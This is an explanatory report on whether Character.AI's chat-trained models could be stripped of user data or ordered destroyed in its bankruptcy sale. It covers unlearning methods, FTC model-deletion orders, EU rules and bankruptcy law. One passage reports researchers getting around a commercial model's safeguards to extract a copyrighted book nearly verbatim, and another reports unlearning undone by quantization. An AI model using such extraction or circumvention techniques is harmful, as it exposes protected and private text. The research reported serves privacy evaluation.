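| Deleting the stored chats | None | Very low | Shows that the logs are gone, if someone checks every copy |
| Filtering outputs | None | Low, but continuing | Shows only that the filter blocks the wording tested |
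| Approximate machine unlearning | Adjusts them to suppress chosen material | Usually far below retraining, plus testing | Shows only that certain tests no longer find the material |
| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | Replaces all later training | Often a small share of the original cost | Strong, if the training records are complete |
| Full retraining | Replaces everything | Probably millions of dollars for a mid-sized model | Strongest, but still depends on the records |

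Deleting the logs protects users against the advertising and data broker uses that CFA fears, and it stops the company from training new models on those chats. But it also prevents anyone from using the chats to check whether a model reproduces them, so an auditor would need to test the models before the deletion.

An output filter compares the model's replies with a list of protected text and blocks any match. To block Renee's sentences, the company would have to keep a copy or a digital fingerprint of them. A buyer who holds the model's weights can switch the filter off. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that caught every exact match, but their model still produced close variations. Safeguards in commercial chatbots have also failed. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*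 (2026), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word after the researchers got around its safeguards. The researchers recovered only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so some safeguards work much better than others.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to change the model itself without retraining it from scratch. A typical method runs the training step in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model is less likely to produce it, and continues normal training on other text to limit the damage. The model may then stop producing the unwanted text even though traces of it remain in the weights.

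Several tests have found such traces. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The researchers then applied quantization, a routine way to save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. With 4-bit weights, the figure rose to 83%, while 8-bit versions behaved much more like the unquantized models. Kaiju uses 8-bit quantization, according to Ellis, so this failure might not affect it as the company runs it now. But a new owner could compress the model further to cut computing costs and accidentally bring the material back.

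The number of chats is another difficulty. Weijia Shi and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods in *MUSE* (2024). Most reduced word-for-word copying, but only one avoided serious privacy leakage, meaning signs that the model had been trained on the removed text. The methods also worked poorly for large removals and for repeated requests. Character.AI could need to make large removals, because many of its accounts belong to minors, and repeated ones, because adults could ask for deletion at any time.

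A more robust approach combines unlearning with training a partly new model to imitate the old one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues found that this could match the robustness of full retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. This is the best of these results for unlearning, but the reduction in computation is modest and the experiments used small models.

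Retraining from a clean checkpoint looks more practical for the models built on open weights. A clean checkpoint is a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the unwanted data. Character Technologies could download DeepSeek V3 again and repeat its own fine-tuning without the disputed chats. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the whole training run took about 2.79 million hours of chip time, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. Post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, took only about 5,000 of those hours, or 0.2%. Character.AI's fine-tuning may take much more computing than DeepSeek's, and the company would also have to test the new model.

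Even if the new model's training data contained no user messages, the chats would still have some influence on it if the company fine-tuned it on an old model's replies or used a scoring model trained on the disputed ratings. This would rarely expose anyone's words, but it would weaken a claim to have removed all of the chats' influence. An auditor would have to trace the data used at every later stage, which is possible only if the company has kept good enough records.

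Full retraining may be the only convincing way to remove chats from the Kaiju models if Character Technologies mixed them into the pre-training data and kept no earlier checkpoint. The company has not published what Kaiju cost. Meta reported using about 1.46 million hours of chip time to train Llama 3.1 8B, which is somewhat smaller than the smallest Kaiju model. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $2.9 million, not counting salaries and failed attempts. The buyer could probably afford it, but might have few people who know how the models work, since Disney has hired most of the staff.

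The new owner could also retire Kaiju and use a clean open model instead. This would cost far less, but the characters might become less convincing. After the switch to Pipsqueak 2, one user told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized". A business that depends on people's attachment to its characters has reason to avoid another change like that.

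## Orders to destroy models built on improperly obtained data

A company gains little by retraining a useful model without the data it should not have had, so it will rarely do so voluntarily. Since 2019 the FTC has ordered several companies to go further and destroy models trained on such data, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. CFA correctly told Judge Shannon that this remedy had precedent, but nearly all the precedents are agreements, and none seems to involve a large language model.

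### Why deleting the data may not be enough

Suppose a company collects a million private photos without permission and trains face recognition software on them. If a regulator finds out after the training and orders the company to delete only the photos, the company can keep selling the software.

The World Privacy Forum, a US research group, made this argument about the order the FTC proposed in January 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app company. The group compared leaving the models in use to letting a company act improperly and keep the gains. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

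Chopra contrasted the order with two earlier cases, in which Google paid $170 million for collecting children's personal information and Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking a previous FTC order. JOLT Digest reports that neither company had to give up the algorithms it had derived from deceptively obtained data. Even a very large fine may be worth paying if the company earns more than that from the technology.

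In ordinary disgorgement, if the company with the photos earned $10 million from its software and spent $7 million producing it, a court would usually take the $3 million profit and leave the company the software. An algorithmic disgorgement order would instead require the company to destroy the software, but the company would keep the $3 million unless the order also included a payment.

According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new work, Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls the remedy "model deletion" because he does not consider it traditional disgorgement. Ordinary disgorgement is limited to a company's profit, but a deleted model can be worth far more than the company gained from the disputed data.

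Deletion can also stop a continuing harm, such as a model revealing personal details from its training data. If nobody could recover any photos from the model, a regulator concerned only with privacy could let the company keep it, but one that wants to remove the company's gain would still order it deleted.

### The Everalbum and Kurbo orders

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But Everalbum had turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off. The company also allegedly promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

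Kurbo, a subsidiary of WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), offered a weight-management programme for children as young as eight. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the government alleged that Kurbo collected data from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent. Some of these children first gave an age of 13 or over and later indicated that they were younger. The data included names, email addresses, height, weight and what the children ate. For a time the company gave parents no notice, and later it put the notice among a string of other links.

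The two orders have much the same structure.

| | Everalbum, 2021 | WW International and Kurbo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrong | Face recognition without the promised choice; keeping photos from deactivated accounts | Collecting under-13s' data without proper notice and consent; keeping it too long |
| Data to delete | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, within 30 days; face embeddings made without consent, within 90 days | Personal information from accounts without parental notice and consent, within 30 days |
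| Models to delete | Any "developed in whole or in part" using Ever users' biometric information | Any "developed in whole or in part" using personal information collected from children through Kurbo |
| Deadline for models | 90 days | 90 days |
| Proof | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| Payment | None | $1.5 million civil penalty |

The words "in whole or in part" make both orders very broad. A model trained on ten million photos would fall under the Everalbum order if even one of them came from an Ever user. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* also defines biometric information broadly, covering voices and typing patterns as well as faces.

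Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding if the user agreed within 90 days. A face embedding is a list of numbers that software calculates from a picture of a face to compare that face with others. The clause on models has no exception for consent, so Everalbum had to destroy any model trained on Ever photos even if every user later agreed.

Everalbum could keep material that it had a legal duty to preserve, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC exactly what it was keeping and why, then confirm within 30 days after the duty ended that it had deleted the material. The order also bound the company's successors and required Everalbum to notify the FTC within 14 days of any bankruptcy filing. For 20 years, the FTC could demand records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer to check compliance.

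In the Kurbo case, parents could consent to the company keeping their children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that the company had to tell the FTC how it had notified parents and how many accounts it had covered. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, no earlier settlement under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal children's privacy law, had required the deletion of algorithms.

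The clause on Kurbo's models is broader than the FTC's announcement suggested. The announcement referred to work product that used illegally collected data, but the order's definition covers models made with any personal information collected from children through the programme. There seems to be no public information on whether Kurbo had any such models or how many it had to delete.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

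The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. An app developer working with the firm had invited Facebook users to take a personality quiz, telling them the app would not collect their names or other identifying information. The app collected this information anyway, along with data on tens of millions of their friends. The developer used the data to train an algorithm that predicted personality traits. The FTC ordered the firm to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that originated from it, even in part.

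The FTC issued this order without Cambridge Analytica's consent, although the law firm Mintz (2024) calls it a settlement. The company had filed for bankruptcy and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the Commission decided the case without opposition. The developer and the company's former chief executive did settle.

The FTC used the remedy more often in 2023. It proposed a settlement requiring Ring, Amazon's security camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos the company had unlawfully reviewed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A settlement with the education technology company Edmodo covered models built on schoolchildren's data.

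In December 2023, the FTC reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, and that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused customers whom the software wrongly matched. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. Because Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, the settlement also needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

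The main complaint against Rite Aid was about how it used the technology, whereas the complaint against Everalbum was about how it obtained and kept data. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the FTC initially used the remedy for models created from unlawfully collected data, and how regulators and litigants later sought it in a wider range of cases. A harmful use is a weaker reason to destroy a model, because the company could often stop the use instead.

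### Whether the FTC still uses the remedy

The FTC no longer seems to require model deletion routinely, though it has not abandoned the remedy. The last clear example may be its order against Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, which the FTC finalised in January 2025, in Lina Khan's last week as chair. The order required the company to delete old location data and the products developed from it.

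In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms was among the measures people view as "more extreme". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that he also said all options remained available, but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group that required neither payment nor deletion. Its $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney had not required deletion either.

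The OkCupid case is the stronger evidence of a change because it was about training data. In 2014, OkCupid gave Clarifai, an AI company, about three million users' photos to train face recognition models. The FTC said this broke OkCupid's privacy policy. Clarifai held the resulting models, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, so ordering OkCupid to delete its own models would have achieved little.

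Clarifai deleted the photos and models anyway, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress on 16 April that it had also deleted the models. It did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them. If it had sold them for most of the 12 years since it received the photos, deleting them took away very little of what it had gained.

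Other recent orders are weaker evidence because they were not mainly about AI training. The toy company Apitor agreed in September 2025 to delete children's information on request, as Mondaq reports. The education company Illuminate agreed in December to delete data it did not need, according to LexBlog. The FTC may have left models out of these orders because neither company was accused of building any.

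The agency has also cancelled at least one earlier AI order, against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools. Inside Privacy reports that the agency did so after the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell it to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The Rytr order restricted a product and did not require the company to destroy a model. The review could still affect other orders, although it cannot restore models that companies have already deleted.

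### The legal basis, and how much of a precedent the orders are

The FTC has two main ways to obtain such an order. It can bring an administrative case under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, as it did with Everalbum. If it proves a violation, it can issue an order reasonably related to the unlawful conduct, which the company can appeal to a federal court. The FTC can also sue in federal court, either itself or through the Justice Department, as in the Kurbo case.

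Neither the FTC Act nor COPPA mentions destroying models, so the FTC relies on its general power to prevent violations and correct their effects. A company could argue that deletion exceeds that power because it punishes past conduct. The FTC could reply that selling a product built by deception continues the violation. No court seems to have resolved this dispute, because the companies that might have raised it settled.

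Everalbum gave up its right to challenge the order and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In the Kurbo case, a federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022) shows that both sides had asked for it, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute over whether the models should be destroyed. Ring, Edmodo and Rite Aid also settled.

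There appears to be no reported US case in which a court ordered a company to destroy an AI model over its objection because of a privacy violation. The FTC orders are therefore not quite precedent. The agency has asked for deletion, companies have accepted it, and at least one judge has approved it. But a settlement binds only the parties, who may accept a harsh term to avoid a trial. In a 1961 antitrust case involving the chemical company du Pont, the Supreme Court warned against relying on negotiated orders as authority in contested cases.

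The orders also look less extreme given the FTC's limited power to take money from companies. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception that breaks no specific rule, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route to court to recover money. In a letter about the Everalbum case, the FTC asked Congress for the power to penalise first offences. Without that power, deletion may be the only serious penalty in an order. OkCupid faced neither a fine nor deletion, and mainly had to promise not to mislead people again.

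No such order appears to have covered a large generative language model. The New York Times asked for the destruction of models containing its work when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of books, but the agreement did not require it to destroy its models.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this counted as copying under German law. It ordered OpenAI to stop, but not to destroy the models, and OpenAI could appeal. In this copyright case, the plaintiffs could show that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. Someone whose private conversation was used to train a model may have no comparable evidence.

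### The European test

European law gives regulators a clearer way to order the deletion of a model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The opinion guides those regulators in applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, but is not an order against any company.

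According to the Board, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. A model is not automatically anonymous because its weights are only numbers. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

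A regulator would look at how the company chose and filtered its data, whether it limited memorization during training, and how well the model resisted attempts to extract information. It would also expect documents supporting the company's claims on these points. A model would need to be more resistant to extraction if anyone could download its weights than if only a few employees could query it.

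Regulators can fine a company that used personal data unlawfully, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the part it obtained unlawfully. If the company cannot erase only that part, they may order it to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both. Jones cites this to support orders that cover the models as well as the chats. But the Board said that deletion should depend on the facts and be proportionate, and that regulators could consider whether retraining would correct the problem.

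The opinion also covers models deployed by a company other than the developer. If such a model still contains personal data, the company deploying it should make appropriate checks on whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. The checks should be more thorough when the risks to people are greater. A regulator's finding that the developer broke the law would make it much harder for the company to claim that it did not know.

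If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, however, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later use, even though the developer broke the law when building it. This holds only if the later use involves no other personal data, and regulators could still penalise the original violation. Under the reasoning in the Everalbum order, by contrast, the company would lose the model because of how it was made, whether or not it retained any facial data.

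### Whether destruction is proportionate

The most serious objection to these orders is that the amount a company loses may depend little on how serious its wrongdoing was. Suppose two companies each take the same 10,000 photos without permission. One uses them to train a model costing $50,000, and the other adds them to the training data for a model costing $100 million. If an order covers any model developed "in part" from the photos, the second company loses 2,000 times as much for the same conduct, although the photos probably contributed less to its model.

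Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that model deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in several kinds of case, including the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) suggests using factors that courts already consider when deciding whether to grant an injunction, including what the company knew, how much it was to blame, how the harm to each side compares, and whether a narrower order would work.

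These considerations would probably support the Everalbum order. Everalbum allegedly misled its own users, its face recognition depended directly on their photos, and it could build new models from other data. The case would be much weaker for destroying a general-purpose model because its developer had unknowingly bought a small batch of stolen records. Clarifai falls between the two. The FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing, but its founder had asked OkCupid for the photos, and some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai.

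Supporters of deletion can reply that an exception for small shares of improperly obtained data would reward companies for mixing it with other data. If a court spared any model whose training data was less than 1% improperly obtained, a company could add a million such conversations to 100 million others and keep the model. The threat of losing the model also gives developers a reason to check their data before an expensive training run. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend warns against deletion's excesses but accepts that it can deter violations more effectively and help control continuing harms.

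The reply about deterrence is strongest when violations are hard to discover. If regulators catch only one company in ten, taking back only what that company gained will not discourage the others. But where the law allows a fine, a court could also deal with this by increasing it, without destroying a valuable model.

Everalbum's case shows that a company can survive having to delete its models. The company, which renamed itself Paravision in September 2021, later told the FTC that its face recognition was among the highest ranked in the world. It said it trained this technology on public datasets, images from consenting employees, and purchased images whose suppliers had to obtain consent. The case is useful evidence, although the account of its success is the company's own and face recognition models usually cost far less to train than large language models.

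Deletion can also hurt customers who did nothing wrong. A hospital or school may have built its own software around a model, and a replacement can behave differently even if it is equally good. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining on the same data can produce enough small changes to disrupt other systems. An order could let the company keep the old model running until a replacement is ready, but the company would keep earning money from the old model until then. This was less of a problem with Everalbum, which had closed the Ever app in September 2020, months before the order.

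### Finding the models and checking that they are gone

An order to delete every model developed using certain data works only if someone can identify those models. That may be fairly easy for a small company with one product. A larger company may have trained a second model on the first one's answers, and the Everalbum definition does not settle whether the second model counts as developed using the data.

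This uncertainty can make an order hard to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to improve its data security, because the order did not tell the company specifically what to do. Naming the models and files in the order would avoid this problem, but it requires accurate records from the company that broke the rules. If the records are poor, a court could presume that a model was trained on the data unless the company proves otherwise.

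Destruction orders are harder to apply to copies held by others. The Everalbum order applied to the company, its staff, and people acting with it who knew about the order. It did not require Everalbum to contact customers who might already have its software. The Rite Aid settlement went further by covering outside companies that had received the images. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no order against the developer can recover every copy.

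There is very little public information about how Everalbum deleted its models. The FTC promised to publish the company's one-year compliance report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. In the report, Paravision addresses the deletion clause in one sentence, confirming that it sent the required statements on time. It does not list the models there, describe how it deleted them or mention an independent check.

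An outsider cannot judge from the report whether Paravision deleted every copy. Copying a model's files can take minutes, and deleting one copy does not show whether others remain. This is not evidence that Paravision kept anything. Its separate statements to the FTC may contain more detail, and an executive who lied in them would risk prosecution.

A better order could require the company to list its models and their training data, with a digital fingerprint for each file. An independent auditor could compare this list with training logs, backups and cloud storage bills. The auditor still could not rule out a hidden copy on a private drive, but the audit would make it much harder for the company to keep using such a copy in a product.

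### Removing the data's influence instead

A regulator might avoid some of these costs by ordering a company to remove only the influence of the disputed data. Achille and colleagues call this "model disgorgement", which can be confusing because the FTC orders require the model's destruction. All four researchers worked for Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in alternatives to deletion. They still acknowledge that some of the alternatives work poorly.

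The researchers considered it impractical to retrain models with hundreds of billions of weights after every request. That objection is weaker when a regulator makes one request covering all the disputed data, or when the data was used only in fine-tuning. *Machine Unlearning*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, reports that machine unlearning, which is cheaper than retraining, had not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions.

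Another approach, compartmentalization, requires planning before training. The company divides its data into separate parts, called shards, trains a small model on each and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal shards, removing one person's data means retraining one small model, which takes about 5% of the computing needed to retrain all 20. In one set of image-recognition experiments that Achille and colleagues cite, removing data took as little as 0.3% of the computing needed for full retraining, but the combined model made more errors.

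The saving largely disappears when the improperly obtained data comes from many people. If a tenth of a company's users never gave valid consent, and the company has spread its users randomly over 20 shards, every shard will almost certainly contain data from some of those who didn't consent, so the company must retrain everything. A company could avoid this by putting all the data from a doubtful source in one shard and discarding that shard if necessary, but if it expects to lose the data, it might do better not to use it.

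Differential privacy limits the influence of each person's data from the start by adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, it compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. For any set S of possible trained models, the training method M must satisfy:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is small, adding the person's data hardly changes which model is likely to result. At ε = 0.1, for instance, adding the data makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

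This guarantee also weakens quickly for groups, because the limit for k people is e^(kε). With 100 people and the same ε, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. Orders like those against Everalbum and Kurbo cover many people at once, so a guarantee for each individual cannot show that their combined data had little influence.

Training with differential privacy also lowers a model's quality. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights trained this way, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covered individual passages of training text, not everything a person had written.

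Achille and colleagues also tried replacing the original data with artificial data that resembled it. They generated images from a set of flower photos and trained a new model on only those images to recognise the flowers. Its accuracy was 52%, compared with 96% for a model trained on the real photos. Image generators have improved greatly since 2023, so the gap may now be smaller. But better artificial data also preserves more of the benefit of the data the company had no right to use, which is a different problem for a regulator.

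## Whether Character.AI's models could be ordered destroyed

A court could probably order some Character.AI models destroyed if a state or the FTC proved that the company had built them with data it had no right to use. No court or regulator has made such a finding, and none appears to have asked for destruction. The matter is urgent because the sale is due to transfer the models, on or about 31 December, to a buyer that had no part in training them.

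### What someone would have to prove

Several relevant facts are hardly in dispute. Character.AI acknowledges that it trains models on users' interactions, more than 2.1 million US accounts belong to people who said they were under 18, and popular therapist characters promised confidentiality. But a company can lawfully train on chats, so anyone seeking the models' deletion would also have to prove that Character.AI had no right to use particular chats.

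COPPA is the obvious law for the youngest users, and both the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it. Its parental consent rule applies only if the service is directed to children or the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Character.AI presented itself as suitable for people aged 13 and over, so it would probably argue that neither condition is met. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), Kentucky mentions chatbots based on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street. These are useful evidence that the service appealed to young children, although users created many of the chatbots.

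COPPA would not cover a 15-year-old's chats, so a state would need to use its own privacy or consumer protection laws. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Kentucky also sued under its Consumer Data Protection Act over the lack of age checks and parental consent. That Act took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before the state sued, so it is a weak basis for ordering the destruction of models the company trained earlier. Kentucky's general law against deceptive business practices is decades older.

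A deception case could cover adults too. Suppose the sea captain had told Renee that their conversation would stay between them, and the company then trained a model on it. A state could argue that she wrote about her debts only because of that promise. The company could answer that its policy disclosed the training, and that training on a chat is different from sharing it. A court might accept that defense more readily for a sea captain than for a "therapist". If the state won, it would still have to identify the chats that misled users, perhaps by searching the archive for such promises.

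The states' main legal argument in the bankruptcy is that state law bars the company from selling personal information. That argument is weaker when applied to the models, because a law against selling chats doesn't make it unlawful to have trained on them. The states would need to show either that the training itself broke a law or that the weights contain personal information. The second depends on how much the models have memorized.

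Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in 2024. A trial might have shown whether the company trained its models on his chats, but Jones reports that the parties settled and the case ended in October 2026.

### Which models used the data

Proving a violation would not identify which models to delete, and the company's public descriptions are little help. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* quotes the company describing its models as "trained from the ground up with conversation in mind", which explains their purpose but not what data went into them.

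Better evidence may exist. Jones reports from the states' filings that Character Technologies assured its proposed buyer that its records identified, "in material respects", where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied to it.

Three hypothetical models show how such records could be used. Suppose a court has ruled that the company had no right to train on chats from minors' accounts, and an auditor examines the records.

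| Model | What the auditor finds in the records | Order covering models built "in whole or in part" with the chats | Order covering only models trained directly on the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An open model fine-tuned on 2 million chats from accounts registered to adults | Keep, if the ages are right | Keep, if the ages are right |
| B | The same open model fine-tuned on 10 million chats, 600,000 of them from minors' accounts | Delete | Delete |
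| C | An open model fine-tuned on a million replies from Model B, with no users' chats | Probably delete | Keep |

A destruction order would clearly cover Model B, because the records connect it directly to the chats. Whether the order covers Model C depends on its wording, because Model C has never processed a child's message but learned from a model that had.

Model A appears safe if the recorded ages are correct. But if 1% of its chats came from children who had claimed to be adults, it was trained on 20,000 children's chats, and an order with the "in whole or in part" wording would cover it. Taken literally, such an order could require Character.AI to destroy every model it has trained on a large number of chats. A court could avoid this by accepting the recorded ages unless the company had reason to doubt them.

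Good records can therefore justify keeping a model as well as deleting it. Without them, a court would have to choose between keeping Model B for lack of proof and deleting Model A as a precaution. The buyer also has reason to want the records checked, because a regulator might later try to take away the models it is paying for.

The company gave the assurance to a buyer, and nobody outside the deal seems to have published a check of the records. The phrase "in material respects" also leaves room for gaps. A missing file might hardly affect the price but could be the only record of a model trained on children's chats.

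The word "transferred" may be a bigger problem, because it may limit the assurance to data that goes to the buyer. The company has since said it will leave minors' data out of the sale, so the assurance may no longer cover minors' chats, which are the most disputed. The assurance may also be one of the contract's representations on privacy and consent, which Rijo reports will expire at closing.

Removing all 600,000 minors' chats from the sale would not change the weights of Model B or any other model the company has already trained. The company does not say in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* whether any of the models it is selling was trained on the excluded chats.

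### What the states, CFA and Jones want

According to Jones, the states asked Judge Shannon in their 20 November filing to exclude specific categories of sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. This request does not go as far as the FTC orders the states cited, because Character Technologies would still own any model the judge excluded.

But if sensitive data includes adults' chats about their health or sexuality, the request would cover almost any model trained on a broad sample of Character.AI conversations. Granting it in full might leave Smirks and Pangs with few or none of the models that run the platform.

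In its letter, CFA raises the same concern but, according to Rijo, does not request a particular order. The judge could still respond by asking the company how it trained its models.

Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built the models and whether anyone should be allowed to buy them. Jones accepts that the court has reason to sell the assets before they lose value, but argues that deleting minors' chats would neither prove that the models no longer contained them nor remove the commercial benefit the company had gained.

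The argument for checking first is strong, because the models will be harder to deal with after the sale. Jones also suggests that the FTC cases show how Judge Shannon could apply a remedy to the models. This is less convincing, because the FTC obtained those orders by accusing companies of breaking the law, and a judge considering a sale has a different job.

Neither Character Technologies nor Smirks and Pangs appears to have replied publicly to the request about models. They could argue that model weights are not personal information, that the company disclosed its training, and that removing the models would destroy a business people still use. The company's announcement of 2 December contains none of these arguments.

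### What the bankruptcy judge can do

At a sale hearing, the judge asks whether the company has a good business reason to sell, whether it ran a fair process and whether the law allows the sale. He doesn't hold a trial on how the company behaved in 2023, so he could approve or refuse the sale without deciding whether the training was lawful.

An order to destroy the models would be an injunction, and bankruptcy rules generally require anyone seeking one to bring a separate lawsuit within the case, called an adversary proceeding, in which the company can demand evidence and answer the accusations. The states' objection to the sale is not such a lawsuit. If Judge Shannon ordered destruction at the hearing on 7 and 8 December without the company's agreement, he would invite an appeal.

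The special rule on customer data probably doesn't apply to the models either. The Bankruptcy Code defines personally identifiable information as certain information that an individual provided to the company, and the company produced the models' weights itself. A state could argue that a model able to reproduce Renee's chats still contains what she provided, but it would need evidence that the model can reproduce them.

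The ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, can still advise on the models, because her review covers AI-related assets as well as chats.

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale of 23andMe in a 2025 opinion, *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, that both helps and hurts the states. 23andMe and its buyer argued that bankruptcy law overrode state limits on transferring customers' data. The judge found that the Bankruptcy Code did not settle the point for a commercial company and that earlier cases favoured complying with state law. The opinion does not bind Judge Shannon, but it supports the states' view that bankruptcy does not let companies avoid their laws.

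The states that were still objecting lost anyway. 23andMe planned to move its data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. According to *Chrome Holding Co*, a case summary from the legal research service Midpage, the court held that the genetic privacy laws did not require customers' separate consent for this. The judge approved the sale even though the ombudsman had been unable to conclude that it would comply with those laws. To block a transfer by Character.AI, the states would likewise need a law that clearly prohibits it. They had fairly specific laws about DNA, but there seems to be no state law that specifically forbids selling a model trained on chats.

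Judge Shannon's power is mainly over the sale. He can block the transfer of particular models to the buyer, or approve the sale only if the parties accept conditions. He doesn't have to find anyone guilty to do this, so it is much more likely than an order to destroy the models.

### A separate case by a state or the FTC

Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments using their police or regulatory powers. Kentucky can therefore continue its lawsuit and enforce an order to stop unlawful conduct, but it cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. CFA and individual users have no such exception.

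The exception fits model deletion quite well, because deletion is meant to protect the public and involves no payment. It covers government action affecting a bankrupt company's property, so the company couldn't defeat an order just by arguing that the models are valuable. A state wouldn't need permission to begin, though the bankruptcy judge could still block a particular action.

Kentucky is the most obvious candidate to seek deletion, since its lawsuit already challenges the way the company trained on users' data. The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties, according to State AG Report. It could try to add a request for deletion, but it would first have to prove its allegations, and the case, filed in January 2026, is unlikely to reach judgment before the sale closes.

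After the sale closes, an order against Character Technologies alone would achieve little, because the buyer would have the models. Kentucky would need to add Smirks and Pangs to its case or start another one.

The FTC could also sue, and it took action over the algorithms of Cambridge Analytica and Rite Aid while both companies were in bankruptcy. But its only public action on Character Technologies has been to order the company to provide information, in September 2025, and its recent settlements suggest that it would be reluctant to seek deletion. Jones also wants European data protection authorities to examine any transfer covered by the GDPR, which gives them clearer power over models.

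### How the sale could protect the buyer

A later case against Smirks and Pangs would have a serious weakness, because the buyer will own the models but Character Technologies collected the chats and did the training. If a state sued in 2027 over a model trained on chats from 2024, the buyer would cite the sale order. Its contract requires that order to include a finding that frees the buyer from liability for earlier "user interactions".

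Courts have given such orders considerable force. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware allowed American Airlines to buy TWA's assets free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees. In 2024, Texas sued General Motors, alleging that it had collected information about people's driving and locations and disclosed it without properly telling them. The alleged conduct began in 2011, two years after a new company bought the carmaker's business out of bankruptcy.

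Texas later added allegations about the old company, some going back to the 1940s. It said it did not hold the new company responsible for them and only wanted a jury to consider them when setting the penalty. New York bankruptcy judge Martin Glenn ruled in *In re Motors Liquidation Company* that even this use violated the 2009 sale order. Texas had argued, among other things, that the Bankruptcy Code exempts regulators from the halt on lawsuits, but Glenn barred the state from proceeding until it removed the old company's conduct from its complaint. Texas could still pursue its claims about the new company's own conduct.

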